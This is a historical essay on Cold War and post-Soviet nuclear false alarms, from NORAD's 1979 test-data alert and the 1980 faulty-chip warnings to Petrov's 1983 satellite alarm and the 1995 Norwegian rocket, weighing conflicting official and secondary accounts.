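NORAD had already launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, had also left Andrews Air Force Base, without the president or the secretary of defense on board. Brown told Carter that the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft needed review.

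Popular accounts often describe a much wider alert. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says the bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says bomber crews ran to their planes. Brown told Carter that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no extra alert measures for any nuclear forces. He had some reason to make the story reassuring, since his memo also suggested points to stress with Congress and the allies. But when SAC started its bombers' engines the following June, he told Carter so plainly, and it is hard to see why he would have hidden the same thing in November. The popular accounts may have confused the two alarms.

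### Six minutes or eight

Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack to be false less than six minutes after the first alarm. American diplomats gave the allies the same figure in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) to NATO. But according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data reached the live system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD gave its assessment that no attack was under way. (A headline on the National Security Archive's 2020 collection has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. This is almost certainly a slip, since every other account has the opposite.)

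The two figures probably measure different things. Brown distinguished between noticing the anomalies and making the official assessment, so the conference may have agreed after six minutes and NORAD may have given its formal assessment after eight.

Both figures are long compared with the three minutes that warning crews now have for a first judgment. By the estimates used earlier, reaching the president, briefing him and getting the Minutemen to high altitude take another nine and a half minutes. In an ICBM attack with a 30-minute flight, an eight-minute assessment would have left the president twelve and a half minutes to decide whether to launch. But the screens also showed submarine missiles, which might have arrived in fifteen minutes. That would have left five and a half minutes for the assessment and the decision combined. By the time the officers were sure, it would have been too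 late to launch before the first warheads landed.

### The "training tape"

The data behind the false alarm came from a recorded scenario meant to test the new computers, and the State Department's cable to NATO mentions a "test tape". Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and forty years later UPI (2019) was still describing the cause as a missile launch drill. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion, and the investigation did not establish that anyone had loaded anything by mistake.

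The investigators never found out how the data reached the live display. In March 1980, NORAD's commander sent the Air Force chief of staff the results of a four-month investigation (Hartinger, 1980). His staff could not reproduce the failure, which involved a device called the Message Generator Recorder, even in a final test on 14 February. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

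Brown had by then assured Carter that it could not happen again, because no one could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two occasions in March 1980 when test data passed as real. On 5 March, during trials of the new Pave Paws radar on the West Coast, a computer mistook a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position.

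No forces reacted on either day. Everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the 6 March test, and the command posts were already talking on an open voice line, so they knew immediately what had happened. The new precautions did not keep test data out of the system, but they made the data much easier to recognise.

### How reassuring was November?

Brown found the November episode reassuring overall. He thought the staff had shown good judgment and the system had corrected its errors before they could cause more errors.

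Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the alarm was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of records from his presidency. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said he could not work out from it what had happened. His complaint seems fair, since nobody at NORAD could work out what had happened either. When Senator Hart asked why no one had told the president at the time, NORAD's officers replied that they had thought from almost the beginning that the warning was very probably false.

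The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message about the danger of such errors. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed it as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took it more seriously. In a memo (U.S. State Department, 1979), he asked whether Washington would not worry if a similar Soviet alarm sent a dozen planes into the air. He also wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. His "not rare" is hard to reconcile with seven alarms in eighteen years, unless he was counting minor ones that the White House left out.

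### Who woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, a National Security Council staff member who later became secretary of defense. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

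Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and in 2012 the National Security Archive also linked the call to that alarm. Kimball (2019), in an article for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, but the Inter Press Service copy of the article gives November.

The June date fits better. That alarm ran from about 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. in Washington, and the count on SAC's screen went from 200 missiles to 2,020, which is closer to Gates's 250 and 2,200 than November's 1,400 is. Three phone calls would also fit more easily into half an hour than into November's six minutes. Odom was awake during the June alarm, because he monitored the Pentagon's conference call that night and described it as "eerie". UPI also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but it may have taken that time from the Gates story. A press report from the time, summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts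 U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), places the November alarm only in the "morning" and adds that officials did not think it urgent enough to notify the top of the government.

Another alarm came on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon called Odom at 4 a.m. about a single missile off Oregon. This alarm may have added to the confusion, but officers decided that night not to bring in Brzezinski.

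June still does not fit very well. No call to Brzezinski appears in Brown's memos, the Senate report or the memo Brzezinski sent Carter the next day. If Odom joined only when the Threat Assessment Conference began, he came in at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false, and is unlikely to have reported an all-out attack. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's recollection many years later and probably combined details from more than one night. Whatever the date, little in the records supports the idea that Carter was a minute away from hearing a recommendation to retaliate.

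### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The chip first caused trouble on 28 May 1980. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the Pentagon's backup command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The false readings were too brief for anyone to act on, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The next failure lasted much longer. The fullest account is *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo Brown sent Carter on 7 June. NORAD's own chronology is in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a staff captain. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) combines these with the Senate report to reconstruct events minute by minute. The table follows that reconstruction, in Washington time.

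| Time (a.m.) | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and 200 after another eighteen seconds |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | With SAC's screen clear again, crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
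| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards the screen shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally assesses that there is no attack |
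| 2:57 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Only Hart and Goldwater mention that SAC telephoned NORAD at the start and heard that NORAD had no sign of a launch. They also say the Pacific Command's plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. But NORAD's chronology puts the takeoff three minutes before the formal assessment and eleven minutes after NORAD had called the data false. The senators may have meant that earlier judgment. The plane stayed up for several hours.

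Podvig seems to have misread a source when he found a further conflict, over the president's airborne command post. According to the fact sheet that Carter had read and Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the plane taxied into position for take-off on 3 June before the senior watch officer told it to hold. Podvig contrasts this with Odom's remark that the plane did not move, but that remark comes from the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which is about the alarm three days later.

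### How zeros became missiles

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that their communication lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with fields for the numbers of submarine-launched missiles and ICBMs. These fields held zeros when there was no attack.

A small computer called the communications multiplexer formatted the message for transmission. One of its chips, which cost 46 cents, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, changing different digits in the messages to different command posts. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200, and 0000 could become 2020. The command posts' screens displayed whatever number arrived.

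In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. But Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May, or the six that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June. A 6 (0110) and a 9 (1001) each need two wrong bits, so either the chip failed in more than one way or there was another fault.

NORAD's own screens received their information by a different route and never showed the false missiles. This made it easy for NORAD's officers to recognize that the alarm was false. But they could not see what everyone else was seeing, because they had no display of their outgoing messages.

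The day after the alarm, nobody knew the cause. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that the "mysteries" of this and other recent incidents had so disturbed the Pentagon that it had ordered a major review. By mid-June the engineers suspected the chip, but in July Brown reported that NORAD could not reproduce the failure in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. By October a contractor had concluded that the chip had caused the alarm, and several laboratories had ruled out tarnished pins as the reason it failed.

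### What gave the error away

Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. No sensor had detected any missiles. The numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed without exploding must have been especially hard to believe. Finally, the command posts were receiving reports of quite different attacks.

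The missing sensor data were easy to notice because the same boards displayed both the sensor readings and the computer's output. According to Brown, this made the duty officers suspect a false alarm from the start.

The other two clues depended on the fault being random. In November the computers had sent out a scenario written to resemble a Soviet attack, and it appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. Officers recognized that alarm as false mainly from the absence of sensor data. If the chip in June had sent every command post the same plausible number, officers would again have had to rely mainly on sensor data, which for ICBMs would have come only from the satellites.

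### Why the engines started, and why the call grew

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack, and could do so without waiting for a conference. Brown told Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. It could not wait for certainty while the bombers were on the ground. On 3 June, the crews shut the engines down again after about two minutes.

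It is harder to explain why the Pentagon duty officer raised the discussion to a Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49. NORAD had reported at 2:28 that its sensors were clear and at 2:40 that the data was false. Its chronology also seems to show that the false indications ended at 2:43.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig calls this "way too generous" and asks why the officer could not have ended it much earlier. Brown says only that the upgraded conference asked NORAD for an assessment, which NORAD had in effect already given.

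The Pentagon duty officer may have convened the higher conference partly because he wanted a formal judgment that would let him close the call. Under the procedure the senators describe, a Missile Display Conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. The "false" at 2:40 apparently came from the officer running NORAD's command post, and the formal "no" came only at 2:54. But the duty officer didn't need the higher conference to get that judgment. On 6 June NORAD gave its "no" during a Missile Display Conference, and the call ended thirty seconds later.

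The Threat Assessment Conference was apparently called to end the alert, but it put another aircraft in the air. Such conferences automatically set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because this one had begun.

### The same fault three days later

After 3 June, NORAD installed a software check to catch the error, and the command posts set up a permanent secure telephone connection called Voice Tell. NORAD also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD was trying to find the fault by reproducing it. Brown did not mention this in his memo to Carter the day after the second alarm.

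On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, and the software check did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds the Pentagon's screen showed six missiles and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its formal "no" three and a half minutes after the first false display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, and the conference ended almost immediately.

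SAC did not end its own alert until seventeen minutes after the first display, thirteen minutes after the conference had finished. It may have waited because the false numbers kept appearing for most of that time, but everyone had known for three days that the system could produce them.

The starting time is uncertain. Hart and Goldwater give 3:38 p.m., and NORAD's paper gives 19:49, which would be 3:49 p.m. in Washington if NORAD was using Greenwich time. The sources also disagree about how far the alarm went, which is more important. GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June, but this is probably wrong, because Brown, NORAD's paper and the White House memo of that day all report that the incident ended below that level.

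### The repairs

NORAD first switched to its backup computer, which used completely different hardware and software. This took the suspect device out of use, but officers lost some displays they used for detailed attack assessment. Every command post would now receive the same information, which would avoid the confusion of 3 June. But a new fault might then send the same wrong numbers to every post, and officers would lose one of the clues that had helped them, the differences between posts.

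To prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm, NORAD built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, a working equivalent of the system in the mountain, for $16 million. It had asked for much the same thing before the alarm. Once the Pentagon treated the matter as urgent, approvals that normally took twelve to eighteen months took less than two. Even so, the facility did not begin operating until 29 September 1980, after the June alarms.

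NORAD dealt most directly with the June failure by changing the format of the line check. It became an ordinary communications test message with no spaces for missile numbers, so a bad chip could still garble it but could no longer make it look like an attack warning. NORAD also added software to compare each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. A new display let officers see what they were sending, and GAO reported that NORAD's commander now had to release all outgoing warnings.

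SAC also changed its rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD's paper appears to describe a stricter version, in which SAC would wait until it had direct sensor data or NORAD reported at least medium confidence in its own system. Both sets of data were already on the same boards, so the comparison should have taken very little time.

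On 13 June the Pentagon held a conference call to make sure all the commands understood the revised procedures. Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen described the call in a memo to Brown. The government declassified part of the memo in January 2025, but the passage setting out what the commands had agreed to do is still secret.

Hart and Goldwater thought the rules for buying government computers were also a serious problem, and they wanted NORAD exempted because it had to follow the same procedures as an office buying payroll machines. GAO found no connection between those rules and the false alarms, which it blamed on procedural errors and inadequate checks on outgoing messages. It attributed the 427M's wider troubles to fragmented management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work. GAO's explanation of the alarms is more convincing, because a newer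 computer sending the same line check through the same kind of faulty chip would have produced the same false missile warnings.

### Good judgment or good luck with the checklist?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. They said the electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown also emphasised these human safeguards in his suggested answers to press questions, and he told Carter that the right people had recognised the false warning within two or three minutes.

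In private he was more worried than he had been in November. He could not blame a testing mistake this time, and he wrote that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He also feared that after enough false alarms someone might ignore a real one. In July he warned Carter to expect another false alert some day from an unrelated malfunction.

Podvig draws a much less favorable conclusion from the same records. He thinks they show that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers had direct evidence from the satellites and some of the radars that no attack was under way, yet they kept responding to random numbers on a screen. In his view, they should not have convened a Missile Display Conference on either day in June, and had no good reason to convene the Threat Assessment Conference. They were following procedures written on the assumption that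 the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and no checklist covered a machine they did not trust.

The two verdicts mostly answer different questions. The senators found that nobody had taken an irreversible step, while Podvig found that the officers often did not act on what they knew. On 3 June they recognised the false alarm in two or three minutes but took 32 minutes to close the conference, longer than an ICBM's flight.

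He is perhaps too hard on SAC for its first response. SAC started engines on any warning so that the bombers would not sit on the runway while people argued about the evidence, and doing so had little downside. His criticism is more convincing for 6 June, when SAC had an open telephone line to NORAD and knew about the fault, but started the engines anyway. The change in SAC's rule suggests the Pentagon saw the problem too.

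Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. They thought checklists were essential under such pressure, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. Podvig sees a risk in training officers to worry that stray data could be the start of a real attack, because an officer who expects an enemy to hide an attack behind a malfunction will find it harder to dismiss a malfunction.

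Podvig also asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a number. In 1980 SAC could ask NORAD whether its sensors had detected anything, and NORAD's officers could look. He argues that if the officers had not known how the system produced its assessment, calling them might not have settled the matter.

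## False alarms from misread signals: 1983 and 1995

The best-known Soviet and Russian false alarms began with real signals that were misread. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite picked up sunlight, and its software reported American missiles. In January 1995 a Russian radar tracked a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Popular accounts present both as moments when one man's decision prevented nuclear war. How close either came to war depends largely on how Moscow would have responded to a warning, and it would probably have done less than many of these accounts assume.

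### From the satellite centre to the General Staff

Officers at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement south-west of Moscow, ran the Soviet early-warning satellites. They reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. In Podvig's reconstruction (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025), the system graded each alarm as, for example, a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. It apparently sent some alarms to the top automatically, before the lower centres sent their assessments.

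If the General Staff's duty officer considered an alarm valid, he would call the leadership over the secure Kavkaz network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone. If the leaders agreed to act, they would send a preliminary command from portable Cheget terminals, the "nuclear suitcases".

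In peacetime, the Soviet equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch, so leaders could give the preliminary command on weaker evidence. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could choose not to respond. Gennady Khromov, a retired defence-industry official, told Podvig that they might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single explosion.

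This procedure grew out of a dispute in the late 1960s, when rival missile designers promoted different strategies. A government commission recommended riding out an attack, and the Soviet leadership rejected launch on warning. The designers of the new command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack as it defined the term, which according to Podvig meant that the launch order would still have depended on detecting explosions.

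### Would they have waited?

Soviet leaders had less time than American ones because they had no radars abroad, closer to the path of incoming missiles. In a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact. But he said commanders did not consider it confirmed until radars had established the missiles' trajectory, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed.

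If the remaining steps took Soviet officers as long as in the American estimates used earlier, Soviet leaders would have had a minute and a half to decide, compared with seven and a half minutes for an American president who waited for radar.

Korobushin was much more optimistic. He said that an order took 13 seconds to reach all the launch sites and that the missiles needed 60 seconds to prepare. On those figures, the leaders could take ten minutes to decide and still have nearly three minutes to spare. That seems generous, because it allows no time for assessing the warning or finding the leaders. But he had been responsible for the control systems, and he said their main purpose was to allow a launch as soon as an attack was detected. His Russian term for this, "retaliatory-meeting strike", can also mean launching under attack, but his timings make sense only if the missiles leave before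 the first warhead lands.

Other evidence also counts against the view that Moscow would simply have waited. Viktor Surikov, who spent more than thirty years building and testing missiles, told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because well-informed leaders doubted that their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) concluded from the same interviews that the Soviet Union had prepared extensively both for launch on warning and for pure retaliation. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reported that in about 1972 Soviet planners adopted the concept of a warning system that could support launch on warning.

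These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate Soviet capabilities from Soviet plans. Podvig accepts that the leaders could have ordered a launch on warning data alone, but argues that they had little reason to take the risk, because their plans for retaliation did not require most of the force to survive. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

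This is a good argument about motive, but the preliminary command was built into the equipment, while waiting for explosions seems to have been a practice that leaders could have abandoned that night. Podvig's account of that practice relies heavily on Khromov and on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Russia's current doctrine mentions launching on warning.

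### Perimeter and the Dead Hand

A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating risks losing its leaders in the first few. The Soviet Union prepared for this with a backup system called Perimeter, which used special missiles to transmit launch orders directly to the silos if other communications failed. A preliminary command gave a reserve command post conditional permission to order a launch. Its officers first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that they had lost the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

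People often call this system the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic. Korobushin said in December 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. He said that light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would trigger it, but that it was switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and nobody had ever put it into use.

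Surikov's version fits better with the one document from the period that bears on the question. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a fully automatic retaliation system, which leaders would activate in a crisis after notifying the adversary. He is unlikely to have complained if they had already built one. The record of Korobushin's interview is from notes rather than a tape, and he or the note-taker may have confused the working command missiles with the rejected trigger.

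Podvig says it is unknown how much choice the officers at the reserve post would have had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, summarises a press account in which the decision would pass to one man in a bunker.

The disagreement matters less for false alarms than it might seem, because even the automatic versions required leaders to enable the system first. The Independent reported Bruce Blair's theory that a coded instruction from the Kremlin would activate it. Rijmenants (2010), drawing on an interview with the former party official Vitalii Kataev, likewise writes that decision-makers had to unblock it. A satellite's mistake alone could not have set it off. But if leaders had enabled the system because of that mistake, they would have removed one barrier to a launch.

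### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet military formally accepted its new warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), for service in December 1982. Relations with the United States worsened on September 1, 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. By then, Soviet intelligence had spent more than two years looking for signs of an American first strike.

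Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15 when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Over the next few minutes it reported four more and raised the warning to "missile attack".

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was nearly 32,000 km above northern Europe and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle. Its designers had chosen this angle so that infrared light reflected from the ground and low clouds would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb much of it and make a missile's hot exhaust easier to detect.

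This arrangement does not work for high clouds, because there is much less air above them. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. That night, a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed almost exactly at the sun. As different clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite, the software counted new launches.

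Forden and colleagues called this a guess, since they did not know whether there were high clouds over Malmstrom. It fits well with the Soviet investigation's reported finding that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. In 1984 the Soviet Union also apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. Because the two satellites had very different viewing angles, at least one would always be free of such reflections.

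### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov had the computer's conclusion and the picture from the satellite's sensors. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the operators watching the picture saw no launch. He reported to the early-warning army's command centre that the alarm was false.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for treating the warning as a false alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in 1983, and he did not think the United States would start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and produced false alarms. Chatham House, a London research institute, adds that the computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating. This made Petrov more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in the conditions that night. He later put the odds that the attack was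 real at 50/50.

Some of the evidence against the alarm was weaker than it sounds. Chatham House says that poor conditions kept the crew from checking the warning visually, and if so, their failure to see a missile proved little. It also lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons, but Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two minutes, and on Korobushin's figures the radars would not have confirmed a real attack until about sixteen minutes after launch. Petrov's judgement about how a war would start probably counted for more than the visual or radar evidence.

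According to the Chatham House account, Petrov checked other Oko satellites and their readings matched. This is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation, because a reflection that depended on the exact position of one satellite should not have affected several, unless they were very close together.

### Did he prevent a war?

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the familiar account, suggesting that Petrov's decision after a computer error may have prevented all-out war. Chatham House says the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation, but also that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch under attack, which would have required waiting for explosions.

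The case for this version rests mostly on Petrov's own account and on the tension of that autumn. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which draws on an interview with Petrov, places him at a critical point in the chain that led to the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The book is right about the chain, but Petrov's place in it doesn't show what the people above him would have done.

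Podvig disagrees with the familiar version on three points. First, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors. It had apparently gone automatically through the whole chain, including the General Staff, before he gave his assessment. This is quite well supported, since Petrov's own account suggests that people higher up were calling him for more information.

Second, Podvig thinks other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, according to a semi-official Russian history, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real. The radars would also have detected no missiles. But we have no records of what Petrov's superiors discussed, so the lack of evidence that they believed the alarm is only mildly reassuring. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have had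 both the computer's alarm and the responsible officer's confirmation.

Third, even if Petrov and everyone above him had been fooled, the most serious step the normal procedure allowed was a preliminary command. This is the most important of the three points because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the false alarm. It is only as reliable as the evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions, which is good but contested. Podvig seems to have grown more confident about this over time. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", but in 2025 he described the danger as somewhat exaggerated.

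Some Russian writers go much further. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) calls the popular story propaganda about a routine event. It relies largely on correspondence with Vasily Lata, a retired general, who wrote that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet part of the control loop. That account is hard to reconcile with the satellites' formal acceptance nine months before the incident, and with an investigation that reported to the defence minister.

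The article's better point is that Petrov's account changed between interviews over the years. In some he said he had not been allowed to use information from the operators watching the picture, but in others he said their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide. He also gave different reasons for leaving the army. He believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. In 2004 he said if the army had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers.

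Almost no documents are available to settle any of this. The incident became public only in the 1990s, through the retired general Yuri Votintsev, and most of what we know about Soviet false alarms comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light, but outsiders have no obvious way to check.

Petrov most likely helped end an alarm that would have been dismissed anyway. He could not have known that, and a wrong report from him would have made it harder for his superiors to judge the alarm correctly.

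### A demonstration and a mistaken order

Two earlier errors give some idea of how Soviet officers higher up the chain handled false information. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to all higher command centres, including the General Staff's. NORAD made a similar mistake in November 1979.

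The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. This supports Podvig's view that officers above the site could catch a false alarm. He says the alarm did not activate the launch procedure. But by American estimates, a launch takes nine and a half minutes from the first call to the leaders, so a country committed to launching on warning would have had to start before the cancellation. In March 1979, the system also treated the track of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack, again without activating the launch procedure.

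The other case occurred further down the chain of command. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres, a divisional post, put its unit on alert. Staff at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

Yarynich, the source for this story, called the order a "preliminary command", but he used the phrase differently. According to Podvig, it was an order to raise readiness, the kind the General Staff might send in a crisis, and did not make a launch possible. One unit's obedience therefore did little harm. If it had been a valid launch order, one division would have been more than enough to start a nuclear war. The officers' scepticism is encouraging, but the physical block on launching in peacetime was the more dependable safeguard.

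### A rocket to study the northern lights

At 6:24 a.m. GMT on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway. It was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, much larger than anything previously launched from the site. It flew north and climbed to about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula.

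The rocket's track resembled that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Some Russian accounts say that officers considered the danger that a single warhead exploding at high altitude would blind the radars before a larger attack. Under that theory, a single missile would have been less reassuring than five were to Petrov. The satellites watched the missile fields in the United States, so they could show that no ICBMs had been launched from there but not what had come up from the Norwegian coast.

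Norway had sent a notice a month earlier giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window of nearly four weeks. The alarm most likely happened because the notice did not reach the radar operators. Higgins reported in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, an article for The Independent shortly afterwards, that Norway had also notified airlines and shipping, and that a Russian scientist was at the range on launch day.

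That afternoon the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian air defences had shot the rocket down, but it withdrew the story within about an hour. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear suitcase for the first time, to contact his defence minister and generals and follow the rocket's path.

The dramatic versions of the incident grew largely out of this statement, and Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects many of them. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, believed that senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile*, submarine commanders received orders to prepare for a nuclear response.

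Other people with some knowledge of the Russian system described a smaller event. Former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov wrote that the alarm automatically went up as far as Yeltsin's suitcase, but that officers assessed it within minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey testified in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

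Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He says that no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and that there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after. His source for this is a 2014 message from Blair, which is weak evidence. However, the engineering website GlobalSpec reports that Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Cheget, said the command system was operating in combat mode by the time Yeltsin was alerted. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian general who headed a military research institute, denied that anyone had taken even the first steps towards retaliation.

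Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly and making the Russian army look weak, and he told journalists that the tracking of the rocket had proved it was not. The officers who ran the warning system were also resisting a plan to put it under the Strategic Missile Forces, so they benefited from a chance to impress the president. Higgins reported within about a week that some Western military observers thought Yeltsin had made the story up.

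His account also has an internal problem. He boasted that within a minute the military knew where the rocket had come from, how fast it was going and where it would land. If so, he had little reason to hold an emergency conference. If he did hold one, the officials he described were watching a rocket fly away from them. Nobody has produced evidence that they issued a preliminary command, which would have been the next step.

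The disagreement will probably continue because the Russian government has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* noted ten years after the event. In 2020, Podvig told Russia Matters that he rated the danger at three out of ten and that there had been far more serious incidents during the Cold War. His rating seems about right if the normal procedure still applied in 1995, and there is no sign that anyone departed from it.

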